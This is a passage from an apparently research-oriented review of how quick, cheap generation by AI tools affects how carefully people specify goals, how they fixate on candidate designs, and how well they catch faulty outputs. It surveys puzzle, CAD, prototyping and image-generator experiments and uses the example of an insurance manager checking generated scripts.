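| | An hour to generate, 5 minutes to check | Instant generation, 5 minutes to check | Instant generation, 1 minute to check |
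| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best time to spend specifying (minutes) | 25.5 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Share of candidates acceptable | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Average number of attempts | 1.4 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Expected total time (minutes) | 116 | 19 | 7 |

When generation becomes instant, the manager should cut the time she spends on her specification from 25.5 minutes to about 7. If she kept to her old habit, the whole job would take about 32 minutes instead of 19. A shorter specification therefore doesn't prove that she is lazy. But if she spent only one minute on it, she would have to check eleven scripts on average, and the job would take 56 minutes. Specifying is still worthwhile when generation is instant because each script takes time to check.

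Checking time might fall from five minutes to one because the manager has a good set of automatic tests or because she starts skimming. These are equivalent in the model, which assumes that she catches every failure. At the best specification length, she has to reject an average of 0.4 bad scripts when generation takes an hour, 1.4 when it is instant and 3.2 when checking takes only a minute. If she saves the time by skimming, she has more bad scripts to catch and is more likely to miss each one.

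Like the earlier calculation, the model leaves out the specification's value as a standard for judging the result. If she includes that value, she should write more than the formula gives.

The puzzle experiments suggest that people may cut planning by more than is justified by saving time. In the lockout experiment with the 8-puzzle, the two groups took about equally long overall, although one had to wait more than twice as long after each move. If the group with the longer lockout needed 20 moves, it would have spent 140 seconds waiting. Someone with the shorter lockout who planned just as carefully would have waited only 66 seconds and finished more than a minute earlier. On average, people in that group did not save this time. Similarly, Morgan and Patrick's students with the goal in full view could have planned as carefully as the others without the waiting.

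One explanation is the local bias that Gray and colleagues describe, in which people save a moment now but lose time later. Another is that thinking is tiring and people will take some extra time to avoid it. Morgan and Patrick did not tell their students to be quick or to use few moves, so the students had no particular reason to make the effort.

### From a known goal to an unstated one

A puzzle comes with a complete specification. The 8-puzzle's goal is simple enough to remember, and any arrangement of tiles either matches it or doesn't. All the planning in these experiments concerned how to reach the goal. The insurance manager's difficulty, by contrast, is in specifying her goal. An AI system will work out the steps for her, but it can't account for the lawsuit her firm is facing unless she or one of her documents mentions it.

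The experiments therefore support the claim that people think less about how to reach a goal when attempts take little effort, but they do not show that people also think less about what the goal should be. The effect may well be similar, since both kinds of thinking take effort before they produce a visible result. But a player of the 8-puzzle already has all the information needed to find a better route, whereas a manager who thinks about a prompt for another ten minutes may still not think of legal holds. She might do better to spend the time reading the policy or asking a lawyer.

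People solving a puzzle can learn from a wasted move that a route was bad, but they learn nothing new about the goal. On the rival view, people do learn something about their goal from a faulty script, so attempts that take little effort could help them improve a specification.

Mistakes are also easier to notice and correct in puzzles. Morgan and Patrick's program detected a correct solution automatically, and in both sliding-block studies students who stopped too early had to continue until the patterns matched. They learned at once that they had been wrong, and they had many similar problems on which to improve. A principal who accepts a faulty script gets no such feedback, so if she plans too little, she may notice only that she finished sooner.

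The difference in scale between these experiments and specification writing is harder to assess. The puzzle experiments changed the time a single step took by seconds, and the soft constraints hypothesis applies to choices that people make largely without deliberation. Writing a specification takes minutes or hours, and a professional may do it because of training, a contract or a manager's instructions. Those influences could keep people writing specifications as before when an attempt becomes slightly quicker. But generative AI can cut the time for a whole attempt from hours to seconds, a far larger change than any in these experiments. Only an experiment in which people have to state the goal themselves can show how they respond to a change that large.

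## Design fixation and computer-aided design, 1991 onward

Unlike a puzzle, a design brief leaves much of the goal open, so an engineer designing a bicycle rack must still decide what a good rack would do. Researchers suspect that engineers settle on a solution too early after seeing an example and when working in computer-aided design (CAD), software for building precise digital models of objects. Generative AI resembles both situations because it gives people something that looks finished almost at once. But much of the trouble with CAD seems to come from the effort of building and changing a model, most of which generative AI removes.

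### Copying a faulty example

In 1991 Jansson and Smith published the experiments that introduced the term "design fixation", which means unintentionally sticking to an example or early idea in a way that narrows the range of solutions a designer considers. Their participants, who included final-year engineering students and practising mechanical engineers, had to design a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people or a spill-proof disposable coffee cup. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* reports that half received only the written problem, while the other half also saw a drawing of one possible solution. According to *Design fixation*, a later paper that models the effect, the experimenters asked everyone for as many solutions as possible and presented the drawing as a guide to the format they wanted.

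The drawings contained deliberate faults, including features that contradicted the brief. People who had seen a drawing repeated its features more often than people who had only the text, and they copied the faults too. They kept doing so even when the instructions told them to avoid particular features, as Crilly and Cardoso (2017) recount in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?*

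To score fixation, researchers often list the features of the example and count how many reappear in each participant's designs. They need a comparison group that hasn't seen the example, because some features would appear anyway. Suppose a drawing of a coffee cup has five distinctive features. If designers who saw it include 2.5 of them on average and the comparison group includes 1, the drawing accounts for the difference of 1.5. This difference doesn't establish harm, since copying a good feature may be sensible. Crilly and Cardoso note that definitions differ on whether fixation has to be harmful. Jansson and Smith largely avoid this problem by using examples with faults, because a designer who copies a fault has adopted something that the brief rules out.

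This matters for oversight because the designers had a written specification, and a faulty candidate still influenced their work. If the first script the manager sees counts seven years from the day the account opened, she may repeat that rule in her next request, even though the policy counts from the day the account closed. However, Jansson and Smith asked people to produce designs, not to check the drawing against the brief. Someone who copied a fault while sketching might have rejected it if asked to judge it, so the experiments don't measure false acceptance.

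Experience may give little protection against design fixation. In *Cognitive Effects of Physical Models in Engineering Idea Generation*, a doctoral dissertation from Texas A&M University, Cherickal Viswanathan (2012) found that experts repeated an example's features as much as novices did. Teaching designers about fixation may work better. In *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013) gave Jansson and Smith's three problems to 12 teams of master's students and found that such teaching significantly reduced the number of elements the teams copied.

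Jansson and Smith's participants had not made the drawings, so they had no work of their own to protect. An example can therefore cause fixation even when the designer put no effort into it, and an AI system's first answer takes the designer almost no effort.

### Six rocket engineers

With CAD, designers usually make the model themselves. Robertson and Radcliffe (2009), in *Impact of CAD tools on creative problem solving in engineering design*, began with a case study of six engineers who were developing an experimental rocket engine. Three of them used an advanced 3D package, and the others used a basic 2D one for much less of their time. One of the researchers joined the team, part time for twelve months and later full time for eight, and noted incidents in which the software seemed to help or hinder creative work. From these notes the researchers identified four mechanisms:

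- Enhanced visualisation and communication: CAD made it much easier for the engineers to see and explain their ideas.
- Circumscribed thinking: the engineers designed what the software made easy, sometimes at the expense of what the project needed. As they became more skilled, some also went the other way and made parts more elaborate than necessary.
- Bounded ideation: long days of routine drafting and software faults distracted the engineers from thinking up ideas. The best ideas tended to come in small meetings with plenty of sketching.
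- Premature fixation: as a model became more detailed, the engineers resisted ideas that would mean changing much of it, even ideas that would have solved numerous problems.

The researchers also noticed that a detailed model on a screen gave a group an "illusion of completeness", which discouraged creative thought. This differs from premature fixation as they describe it, in which an engineer resists a change because of the extra work but may still know that the design could be better. A group that thinks the design is complete may not look for improvements at all.

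The case study cannot show that CAD caused any of this. The engineers who did not use the 3D package came up with more ideas, but each group had only three people, so the difference may have come from their personalities or their jobs. The researchers chose not to measure creativity, partly because doing so would have disrupted the team at a crucial time.

### What the CAD survey supports

Robertson and Radcliffe then ran an online survey to find out whether other designers had similar experiences. They recruited people through personal contacts and internet forums about CAD and engineering, and about one in ten of those who saw a forum message responded. Of the 255 respondents, 212 completed the survey. They came from 31 countries, with just over half in the United States, and 88 percent had at least four years' experience.

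| Mechanism | Main survey result | Support according to the paper's abstract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enhanced visualisation and communication | CAD was the most common way of working, even with immature designs | Good |
| Circumscribed thinking | Just over half often went beyond the requirements; 19 percent said that limits of the software or of their skill affected their designs | Good |
| Premature fixation | 5 percent would defend an existing model against a better idea | Good |
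| Bounded ideation | 17 percent might have periods of low motivation | Moderate |

The abstract's conclusions about the last two mechanisms do not match the figures. Only about ten people gave the answer that indicated premature fixation, and the body of the paper describes it as a real problem but "not a widespread" one. But the conclusion lists it among three mechanisms that are "quite widespread". Later papers have tended to repeat the stronger claim. Chester (2010), in *Putting the Design into Computer Aided Design*, cites a 2007 account of the research and reports that it supported the first three mechanisms. Chester also gives slightly different sample figures, 255 practitioners and 32 countries.

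The 5 percent figure came from a question about a hatch that had to close automatically to stop high-pressure gas escaping. Respondents were asked to imagine having spent weeks on a detailed model of a hatch driven by an electric motor, when a colleague suggested using a pneumatic cylinder instead. The new design would be simpler and less likely to fail, but most of their work would be wasted. They could support the change, argue strenuously against it, or write their own answer.

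This was a poor test of fixation. Respondents may not know what they would do, and few professionals would want to say they would reject what one of the answers called "obviously a better idea". The question also gave them the better idea, whereas a fixated designer might never have thought of it. Crilly and Cardoso define fixation as the result of an unconscious bias, which people can hardly report in a survey. The true rate could therefore be well above 5 percent, but the survey provides no evidence that it is.

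In the survey's strongest negative result, just over half of the respondents said that they often went beyond the requirements and aimed for "perfection", which they could not have done without such a powerful tool. Among people who used CAD constantly, 59 percent said this, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Constant users were also less likely to say that the requirements alone determined their designs. These differences may arise because people who like elaborate work choose jobs with a lot of CAD. But if CAD does encourage elaboration, it does so by making extra detail easier to add, so this part of the survey is more relevant to generative AI than the answers about premature fixation.

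### CAD against sketching

A rough idea usually takes longer to model in CAD than to sketch. In *Computer-aided design versus sketching*, Veisz, Namouz and colleagues (2012) followed four final-year engineering students through a 17-week project for an industrial sponsor. The students used CAD from the start, but it generally didn't make their early work faster or better. Its benefits became clear once the design was more concrete. The study observed only one team and had no comparison group, though it also drew on interviews with engineers and teachers.

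*A Study on the Role of Computer-aided Design in Design Creativity* (Parampalli Sreekanth and Viswanathan, 2019) reports a controlled experiment in which 63 students on an introductory engineering course each had to design an innovative table in CAD. One class saw a sketch of an elaborate table, another saw a simple table with drawers, and a third saw no example. Students were told not to reuse features of the example, and their grades depended on creativity. Those who saw the elaborate table still copied significantly more features than either of the other classes. They added about as many new features of their own as the other classes did, so the copying did not replace their own ideas.

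The experiment confirms that students copy when they work in CAD, but it cannot show that CAD makes them copy more, because no students designed a table on paper for comparison. The elaborate table also had more features to copy. If an AI system's candidates have a similar effect, a detailed candidate may leave the manager with a longer list of requirements, including some she didn't originally want.

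Detail and polish may make a candidate design easier to copy, but they should also make it easier to judge. Parampalli Sreekanth and Viswanathan cite a 2015 study by Atilola and Linsey, which found that designers identified the key features of an example more easily from a CAD model than from a hand sketch.

In the most recent comparison, *An empirical study of cognitive load and constraint-driven innovation*, Tufail, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 16 master's students 90 minutes to work on two design tasks, a lamp that opens like a flower and a gift box that opens automatically. Eight students had pencils, paper and simple physical materials. The other eight had CAD and drawing software, unrestricted internet access and generative AI.

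Five of the eight students with traditional tools (63 percent) produced conceptually novel designs, compared with two of the eight with digital tools (25 percent). The students with traditional tools also included five times as many environmental considerations, such as solar power. They tended to start from users' needs and the constraints of the task, while the digital group tended to start from solutions they found online. One student made 43 searches in 44 minutes, and another admitted copying answers from Google.

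We would expect these habits if ready-made candidates displace thinking about requirements, but the study is too small and its groups too different to establish that they do. The students with traditional tools were already skilled at drawing by hand, while the others specialised in CAD and interface design. The study also tested the digital tools together, so it cannot separate the effects of CAD, the internet and generative AI. If chance alone decided which seven students produced novel designs, a gap at least this wide would appear about 31 percent of the time.

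The students also rated their mental effort. Those with digital tools reported more effort unrelated to the design itself, such as managing the software, but found the gift box problem less difficult. Tufail and colleagues suggest that ready-made mechanisms and simulations helped with the box, whereas the lamp had no such template. The reported significance of these differences is doubtful because the tests seem to treat repeated ratings from the same 16 people as if they came from different people.

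### The effort already spent

The rocket engineers' resistance may be an example of the sunk cost effect, in which people stick with a plan because of the time, money or effort they have already put into it. *Role of Sunk Cost in Engineering Idea Generation* (Viswanathan and Linsey, 2013) tested whether this effect could explain fixation on physical models. Cherickal Viswanathan's dissertation describes this fixation in more detail.

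In one experiment, 110 engineering students in five groups of 22 tried to invent as many devices as possible for holding ten sheets of paper together without damaging them. One group sketched its ideas, another also built them from steel wire, and a third built them from plastic, which took considerably longer because students had to make a mould for each model. The other two groups learned how to work with the wire or the plastic but sketched all their ideas before building any. These two groups were included to check whether knowing a material's limits was enough to narrow people's ideas.

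To measure fixation when participants had no example to copy from, judges sorted the ideas into bins of similar ones. A participant's variety score is the share of bins that contain their ideas, so someone with ideas in 3 of 20 bins scores 0.15. An idea's novelty score is higher if few other participants had similar ideas. Viswanathan and Linsey took low scores as signs of fixation.

The models built by the plastic group scored significantly lower than the wire group's on both measures. The wire group did about as well as the group that only sketched, which suggests that building a model causes fixation only when it takes a lot of effort. The results for the sketches were less clear. Both building groups scored below the sketching group. The plastic group's ideas were less novel than the wire group's, but only at the 10 percent significance level, and the two groups did not differ significantly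 in variety. Cherickal Viswanathan attributes this to sketches of devices that used magnetism or electricity, which students could not build with the materials provided. Without those sketches, the results followed the same pattern as the models.

Sunk cost is a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not measure whether anyone was reluctant to abandon an idea. People who spend longer on each model have time to make fewer of them, and fewer ideas tend to fall into fewer bins. The students still had ideas when the session ended, so time may well have limited the variety of what they made. Plastic may also be harder to form into unusual shapes.

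Building also had a clear benefit. Both building groups produced a larger share of working ideas than the group that only sketched, and the wire group did better than the plastic group. A student can see at once that a bent wire fails to grip the paper. In another of the dissertation's experiments, building also helped students drop some of the bad features they had copied from a flawed example. CAD gives less of this feedback. Parampalli Sreekanth and Viswanathan point out that most packages let a designer assemble parts on screen that could not be assembled in practice.

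The improvement seems to have depended on having the models at hand. In an earlier experiment with the same task, the share of working ideas fell when students went back to sketching after building and testing. Cherickal Viswanathan concluded that models help people correct individual ideas but do not quickly change their understanding of how the material behaves. This qualifies the rival view that principals learn what to specify by seeing candidates. The manager's ten scripts might help her correct this request without improving her next one.

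### Which causes of fixation remain when generation is cheap

Robertson and Radcliffe observe that a highly structured CAD model makes small changes easier but large ones harder. A designer can widen a bracket in seconds, but replacing an electric motor with a pneumatic cylinder may mean rebuilding much of the model. It can then be sensible to keep refining the existing design, at least until a different one would be enough of an improvement to justify the extra work. With generative AI, asking for a completely different design takes little more effort than asking for a small adjustment, so this reason for keeping the existing design is weaker.

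Reluctance to discard one's own work should therefore be a much smaller problem with AI than with CAD. Cherickal Viswanathan suggested having one person think of the ideas and another build the models, so that the designer would have no modelling effort invested in an idea. A principal who uses an AI system already has this arrangement. On this account, easy generation should reduce fixation, and CAD studies that attribute fixation to the effort of changing a model are evidence against the worry about easy generation.

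Checking and using a generated script may bring back some of that effort. Even if the script cost only a cent to generate, a manager who has spent 20 minutes checking it would have to spend another 20 minutes checking a replacement. Once other programs depend on the script, replacing it becomes harder still. None of these experiments tested whether the effort of evaluating a candidate makes people as attached to it as the effort of building one.

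People may also commit early to a design because it looks finished, and AI output usually looks finished from the start. The evidence is mostly observational, and the effect is hard to separate from people's attachment to their own work. Chester cites a survey by Hodgson and Fraser (2005) in which only 29 percent of school students were willing to sketch over printouts of their CAD models. Hodgson and Fraser thought the students regarded the images as too precious to alter. Chester then gave ten university students graphics tablets, which let them draw over a digital copy without spoiling the original, and they were happy to do so. There was no comparison group, but the result suggests that the school students may have been protecting a picture they had made rather than treating the design as complete.

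The effect of merely seeing an example is better established, and it does not depend on effort or polish. It should apply to AI output, including [images from a generator](), unless seeing several different candidates weakens the influence of each one.

The puzzle experiments suggest that when scripts are easy to generate, the manager will think less before her first request, while the sunk cost experiment suggests that she will give up a bad script more easily. She has to notice what is wrong with the script first, though, and Jansson and Smith's designers reproduced faults that their own briefs ruled out.

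## Many cheap alternatives: prototyping experiments and image generators, 2006 to 2026

Jansson and Smith showed each designer a single example. An AI system can show the manager ten, and seeing several candidates together may make her more critical of each. Experiments with prototypes give this some support. People found more fault with a design when they saw it next to others, and designers tended to do better work when they made several versions before hearing any criticism. But people who sketched with an image generator, which gave them four pictures for every request, copied more of the example they were given than people who sketched without help.

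### Judging one design or three

In *Getting the Right Design and the Design Right* (2006), Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues tested whether people criticise a design differently when they also see alternatives. They drew three paper versions of a touch screen for controlling a house's heating and cooling. The versions had the same functions, but one used round dials, one drop-down lists and one sliders. Of the 48 students and recent graduates who took part, 36 tried one version each and 12 tried all three. Participants carried out four tasks on each version they tried, such as programming the temperature for a weekend, while someone moved the paper parts to imitate a computer. Afterwards they rated the designs on ten-point scales and said what they liked, disliked and would change.

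| | Dials | Lists | Sliders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average rating, seen alone | 9.08 | 8.83 | 7.92 |
| Average rating, seen with the others | 8.13 | 8.39 | 6.89 |
| Positive comments per person, seen alone | 6.42 | 4.75 | 5.83 |
| Positive comments per person, seen with the others | 2.67 | 2.17 | 2.33 |
| Negative comments per person, seen alone | 1.83 | 1.50 | 1.92 |
| Negative comments per person, seen with the others | 2.50 | 4.08 | 5.08 |

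Each design got lower ratings from people who saw all three, although the difference for the lists was not quite significant. The comment counts come from videos of 24 of the participants. The drop in praise per design means less than it seems to, because people who saw three designs divided their praise among them. Each of them made about seven positive comments in total, slightly more than people who saw one design. But they also made nearly twelve negative comments each, compared with fewer than two. The number of negative comments per design therefore more than doubled, though only the increase for the sliders, the lowest-rated version, was significant by itself.

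Three of the 12 people who saw all the designs rejected one outright, and none of the other 36 people did. This is weaker evidence, because each of the 12 had three designs to reject rather than one. Each group had 36 trials in total, so all three rejections would fall in the group that saw all the designs about 12 percent of the time by chance.

Tohidi and colleagues suggest that people who see only one design don't want to disappoint its makers, and that seeing alternatives makes criticism feel safer. If politeness is the whole explanation, the effect may not carry over to AI, since the manager has no reason to worry about offending a program. They also suggest that trying several designs gives people more experience to judge from, and that effect should carry over. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. It also had no independent measure of design quality, so it can't show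 whether people's harsher judgments were more accurate.

The researchers expected people who saw three designs to suggest more improvements, but the number of substantial suggestions did not change significantly. More than a third of those people's suggestions borrowed a feature from one of the other designs. This is partly consistent with the rival view, because a person can learn what she wants by seeing it in one candidate and missing it in another. Comparing candidates would not help the manager notice legal holds, however, because none of the ten scripts handles them.

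### Testing between attempts

Dow, Heddleston and Klemmer (2009), in *The Efficacy of Prototyping Under Time Constraints*, asked 28 students to build something that would protect a raw egg from a fall, using materials such as pipe cleaners, popsicle sticks and foam. The students had 25 minutes to develop a design, then 15 minutes to build the final version with fresh materials. One group received a carton of eggs and encouragement to test their designs at least four times. Each student in the other group received a single egg, which had to last until the final drop, so they could not test their designs. At the end, the researchers dropped each egg from one foot, then two, and so on until it cracked.

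The students who could test averaged 6.1 feet, and the others averaged 3.3. Among students who had done the exercise before, those who could test averaged 8.7 feet and the others 3.8. Among newcomers, the averages were 4.3 and 2.8 feet.

The experiment varied people's ability to evaluate a candidate design but not the effort of producing one, since both groups could ask for replacement materials. Its result supports the view that people learn what a design needs by trying things out, provided that each trial ends in a real test.

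The students who could not test had good reason to plan carefully, but one of them said she had finished ten minutes early. As a group, they did know how weak their designs were. They predicted 3.1 feet on average, close to the actual result, while the other group predicted 5.9 feet.

Testing improved the students' first ideas but led them to few new ones. Several believed that no other approach was possible, and one said of his design that "this seems to be the only idea". Another student braced his egg with a wooden frame, which broke the egg in a drop from one foot. He knew from the failed test that something was wrong, but he never worked out that the wood was cracking the egg. He added a platform and a parachute and kept the frame.

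### Several versions before any criticism

If people who work on one version at a time tend to stick with it, making several before hearing any criticism might help. *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy* (Dow, Glassco and colleagues, 2010) tested this with 33 people, none of whom were professional designers. They created web advertisements for a student-run design magazine, and everyone made five prototypes and a final version in the same amount of time. Each prototype got a critique of three statements about graphic design, which an experimenter picked from a list of about 50. The 17 people in the serial group got a critique after each prototype. The 16 in the parallel group made three prototypes before getting any critiques, then made two more and got critiques of those.

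The researchers ran all the final advertisements on the social network MySpace for 15 days. During the first five, when the site showed the two groups' work about equally often, people clicked on the parallel group's advertisements 44 times and the serial group's 26 times. Over the whole campaign, the click rates were much closer, at 445 per million showings for the parallel group and 398 for the serial group. The researchers report this difference as significant, but a simple comparison of the totals suggests that a gap this large would arise by chance about 22 percent of the time. Magazine editors and advertising professionals gave the parallel group's work an average of 24.4 points out of 50 and the serial group's 21.7.

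The parallel group's prototypes were also more varied, but variety may not explain their success. The variety of a person's prototypes did not predict clicks or ratings, and people with some design experience produced less varied work than novices but did better. Another possible explanation is how people reacted to criticism. Eight people in the serial group described the feedback as negative, while nobody in the parallel group did. Dow and colleagues think that having several designs makes people less attached to any one of them. People have less attachment to overcome when the output comes from AI.

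Murphy, Floresca and colleagues obtained a similar result with physical objects in *Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design* (2022). They asked 46 first-year engineering students to design a rubber-band-powered device to launch a foam ball into a target ten feet away. Each student submitted two digital models for 3D printing before the final one. Half submitted these two together, and the other half could test the first before designing the second. Neither group received expert advice on the designs.

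In the final competition, nine of the 23 students in the parallel group scored any points, compared with three of the 23 in the other group. The paper reports this difference as significant at the 5 percent level, but an exact test gives a probability of about 9 percent for a split at least this uneven. Murphy and colleagues recall that Dow's group once tried a parallel version of the egg drop and found no difference in performance, perhaps because small defects such as loose tape mattered too much. The evidence for making several versions first is therefore promising but not strong.

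### Sketching with an image generator

People made the alternatives in all of these experiments, but Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a machine makes them, in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*. They gave 60 people with some experience of visual design 20 minutes to sketch as many ideas as they could for a chatbot's avatar. The brief described the chatbot as "kind, loving, caring, and intelligent" and included a drawing of a boxy robot as an example. Twenty participants worked without aid, twenty could use Google Image Search, and twenty could use the image generator Midjourney V4 (its default version in May 2023), which returned four pictures for each prompt.

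The researchers scored fixation and variety much as earlier design studies had, using the robot's 14 features and 83 groups of similar sketches. A sketch's originality was the share of other participants who had drawn nothing in the same group. The table shows estimates from the paper's statistical models, converted into ordinary units.

| | No aid | Image search | Midjourney | Probability that Midjourney was worse than no aid |
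| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the example's features repeated | 24% | 33% | 35% | Over 99% |
| Sketches per person | 5.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 76% |
| Kinds of sketch per person | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 86% |
| Originality (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 97% |

The evidence for fixation is strong. A typical sketch by someone using Midjourney repeated about 4.9 of the robot's features, compared with 3.3 for someone with no aid. But image search had nearly the same effect. The two tools differed by about a quarter of a feature, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates.

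The other results are weaker. People using Midjourney probably made fewer sketches only because they spent part of their 20 minutes on the tool. Image search reduced the number and variety of sketches more than Midjourney did. The researchers call the effects on originality negligible.

Later papers often misreport this comparison. *Inkspire* (2025) and *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describe the Midjourney group's work as less varied than the image-search group's, although it was slightly more varied. *FocusGen* (2026) likewise cites the experiment as evidence that image generators increase fixation compared with "traditional inspiration sources".

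The fixation score can also count features that people did not copy. The robot's 14 features included eyes, ears, a mouth, arms, legs and feet, as well as an antenna and a gripper. Anyone who draws a complete person or animal will repeat many of these without copying the robot. If Midjourney's detailed pictures encouraged people to draw whole figures, their scores would have risen for that reason alone.

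### Prompts and fixation displacement

The Midjourney group wrote 117 prompts, nearly six per person, with an average length of 3.5 words. Forty-four percent of the prompts used at least one word from the brief, and 57 percent contained "robot", "chatbot" or "chatbox". One participant began with "kind loving caring robot". Some said they had borrowed words from the brief because they felt stuck, and others because they wanted to meet its requirements. Only a third of the prompts had neither words from the brief nor any mention of robots.

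Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues think this borrowing caused some of the fixation, because it led people back to the example. Of the 468 pictures Midjourney returned, 206 showed humanoid robots. But copying from the brief is sensible if the aim is to satisfy it, and a 3.5-word prompt has room for only a fragment of the brief. The participants were looking for inspiration and may not have needed to say more. The experiment cannot show whether quick generation made the prompts short, because it had no comparison group that waited longer or paid for the pictures.

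At least one participant judged the pictures against the brief. After asking for intelligent robots, he noticed that the results looked intelligent but not kind or caring, so he tried "Caring robot". The manager could use her six requirements in the same way.

Sketches tended to contain more of the robot's features when the latest pictures did, with a correlation of 0.56. Copying would explain this, and one participant said he would "kind of copy it and then tweak it". But someone who already had a robot in mind would ask for pictures of robots and then draw one, so the correlation doesn't show how much the pictures contributed.

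Some participants avoided copying the example robot but copied the image generator's pictures instead, which the researchers call "fixation displacement". One participant typed "goddess" and drew three similar sketches of a woman's face that closely resembled Midjourney's pictures. The sketches counted as showing little fixation because they shared few features with the robot. Displacement was not inevitable, as another participant started with "dragon", moved on to a robot based on Einstein, and arrived at an abstract design after eight sets of pictures. The researchers describe individual cases but do not estimate how common displacement was. An estimate would require checking whether each participant's sketches resembled the pictures that participant had seen more than the pictures others had seen.

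Displacement could be hard for a principal to notice, because she would feel that she had moved on. The manager might reject a script that counts seven years from the day the account opened, then accept one that counts from the last payment, which is also wrong. A principal is unlikely to reconsider a choice she doesn't know she has made, and *Fixation by Design*, a commentary in Harvard Design Magazine, says that designers may follow the first image a tool generates without a clear moment of decision.

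### Later studies of image generators

Midjourney V4 is now an old model, and some later research conflicts with the 2024 result. *Evaluating the impact of AIGC-Supported design ideation on Designers' cognitive load* (2026) reports that AI-generated images helped designers most in the early stage, when they were looking for many different ideas. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues found harm at that stage. The benefits were more modest in the later stage, when designers were developing an idea. Generated images added novelty and detail, while images that people had selected helped designers resolve their concepts.

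*GenAI and Search Tools in Design Education* describes an experiment similar to the 2024 one. In it, 45 industrial design students worked with no tool, with Midjourney, or with the image-sharing site Pinterest. Searching for images made their concepts more realistic but created a risk of imitation, which again suggests that existing pictures can cause some of the same problems as generated ones.

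Two other explanations concern the prompts and the models. *FocusGen* argues that people who explore by prompting are limited by what they can imagine and put into words. *Inkspire* cites a second study in which designers using text prompts explored little for this reason. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025) argues that the models show fixation of their own, which limits the variety of their output. If both explanations are right, generating more images will not help much unless the person also changes the prompt, and they may not know what to change.

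### AI ideas in a group

The largest experiment on AI ideas found that seeing them made people's answers more diverse. For *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2025), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues collected 3,414 responses from 844 volunteers, who thought of creative uses for a tyre, a shoe, a bottle, a table or a pair of trousers. Before answering, each volunteer ranked several example ideas by creativity. In the control condition, all the examples came from people. In the other conditions, a few or many came from ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, with or without a label identifying them as AI ideas. Each answer became an example for the next volunteers in the same condition, and the researchers started a new chain after every 20 answers.

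The researchers measured diversity with a language model that turns each idea into a list of numbers, placing ideas with similar meanings close together. Answers were more diverse when many of the examples came from AI. The effect size was 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap. A few AI examples had little or no effect. In the control condition, answers became more alike as each chain went on, and including many AI examples prevented this. Creativity, which the researchers scored with a model trained on human ratings, did not change.

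These findings are compatible with fixation. If ten people each copy a different AI idea, all ten are fixated, but their answers still differ. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues measured the range of each person's ideas, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues measured the range of the whole group's. Volunteers in the Ashkinaze experiment each gave only one answer per object, so it cannot show whether AI examples narrowed anyone's own thinking. The control group saw other people's ideas, so the experiment also did not compare seeing AI ideas with seeing no examples.

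The volunteers did not write the prompts either, so their own first thoughts did not shape the ideas they saw. Someone who types "robot" will mostly get robots, so active use may have the opposite effect on a group. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* summarises a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which people who used AI to write stories became more creative individually, but their stories became more alike.

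### Why the results differ

People can benefit from alternatives that someone else made. Tohidi and colleagues' participants had drawn none of the designs, but they still became more critical when they saw three. Of all the people in these experiments, their role was most like that of a principal choosing among candidates.

How the alternatives differed seems more important. Tohidi and colleagues deliberately made three designs in different styles, whereas Midjourney made four pictures from one short prompt, and any assumption in the prompt would tend to appear in all four. The manager's ten scripts have the same problem. She might learn more from three scripts based on different interpretations of the policy, although the advertising experiment suggests that variety alone does not guarantee a better result.

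Feedback may matter as much. Designers can see that something is wrong when an egg cracks or a ball misses its target, but the people drawing avatars had no such sign that another robot was a poor idea. Making another candidate does not provide feedback on the last one. Feedback also has to be relevant. In a follow-up to the advertising experiment, 30 people made advertisements with well-chosen critiques, randomly chosen critiques or none. The advertisements were shown almost equally often, and those made with well-chosen critiques received 203 clicks, compared with 157 for random critiques and 179 for none. Experts also rated the advertisements made with well-chosen critiques highest, but they rated those made with random critiques slightly above those made with none.

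Thinking about the problem before looking at any candidates might also help. The parallel group in the advertising experiment had to come up with three ideas before hearing any criticism. By contrast, the people using Midjourney drew only 10 of their 92 sketches before entering a prompt. But no experimenter randomly assigned some people to define the problem first, so this explanation is untested.

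Researchers used eggs, clicks and foam balls to measure how well a design worked, but nobody judged whether the avatars looked kind, loving, caring and intelligent. A sketch that copied most of the robot may still have satisfied the brief. The avatar experiment is therefore evidence about the range of people's ideas, but not about false acceptance.

None of these experiments varied only how easily people could generate alternatives. In each prototyping experiment, participants either could all get another version on the same terms or all had to make the same number. Ashkinaze and colleagues changed only the examples' source and labels. The avatar experiment gave some people pictures with almost no effort and others none, but the pictures were also polished and detailed, and the people who got them had to learn to write prompts. The image-search group didn't use the generator, yet repeated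 almost as many of the robot's features as the group that did. This suggests that most of the fixation came from looking at pictures rather than from being able to generate new ones.

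## What people learn about their own standards by looking at outputs, 2024 to 2026

The people in the avatar experiment copied much of what they saw, but looking at outputs may also teach people what they want. This is the most serious objection to the worry about cheap generation. Since 2024, researchers have tested parts of it by recording how people's standards change while they judge language model outputs.

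### What people leave out

Evidence that people are bad at listing what they want long predates language models. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to imagine that they had not yet chosen a business school and to write down every objective relevant to the choice. The students then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a list of 28 possible ones, and marked which of those they had already written down. The 62 students who completed the forms correctly ticked an average of 13.6 objectives but had written down only 6.0 of them beforehand. Seventy-one percent had missed at least one of the five objectives they later ranked as most important, and 10 percent had missed the most important one.

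Some students may have ticked objectives just because they sounded sensible, which would exaggerate the gap. But they had all made this decision in real life, so they had good reason to know what mattered to them. An insurance manager who has half an hour to write from scratch will probably leave something out too.

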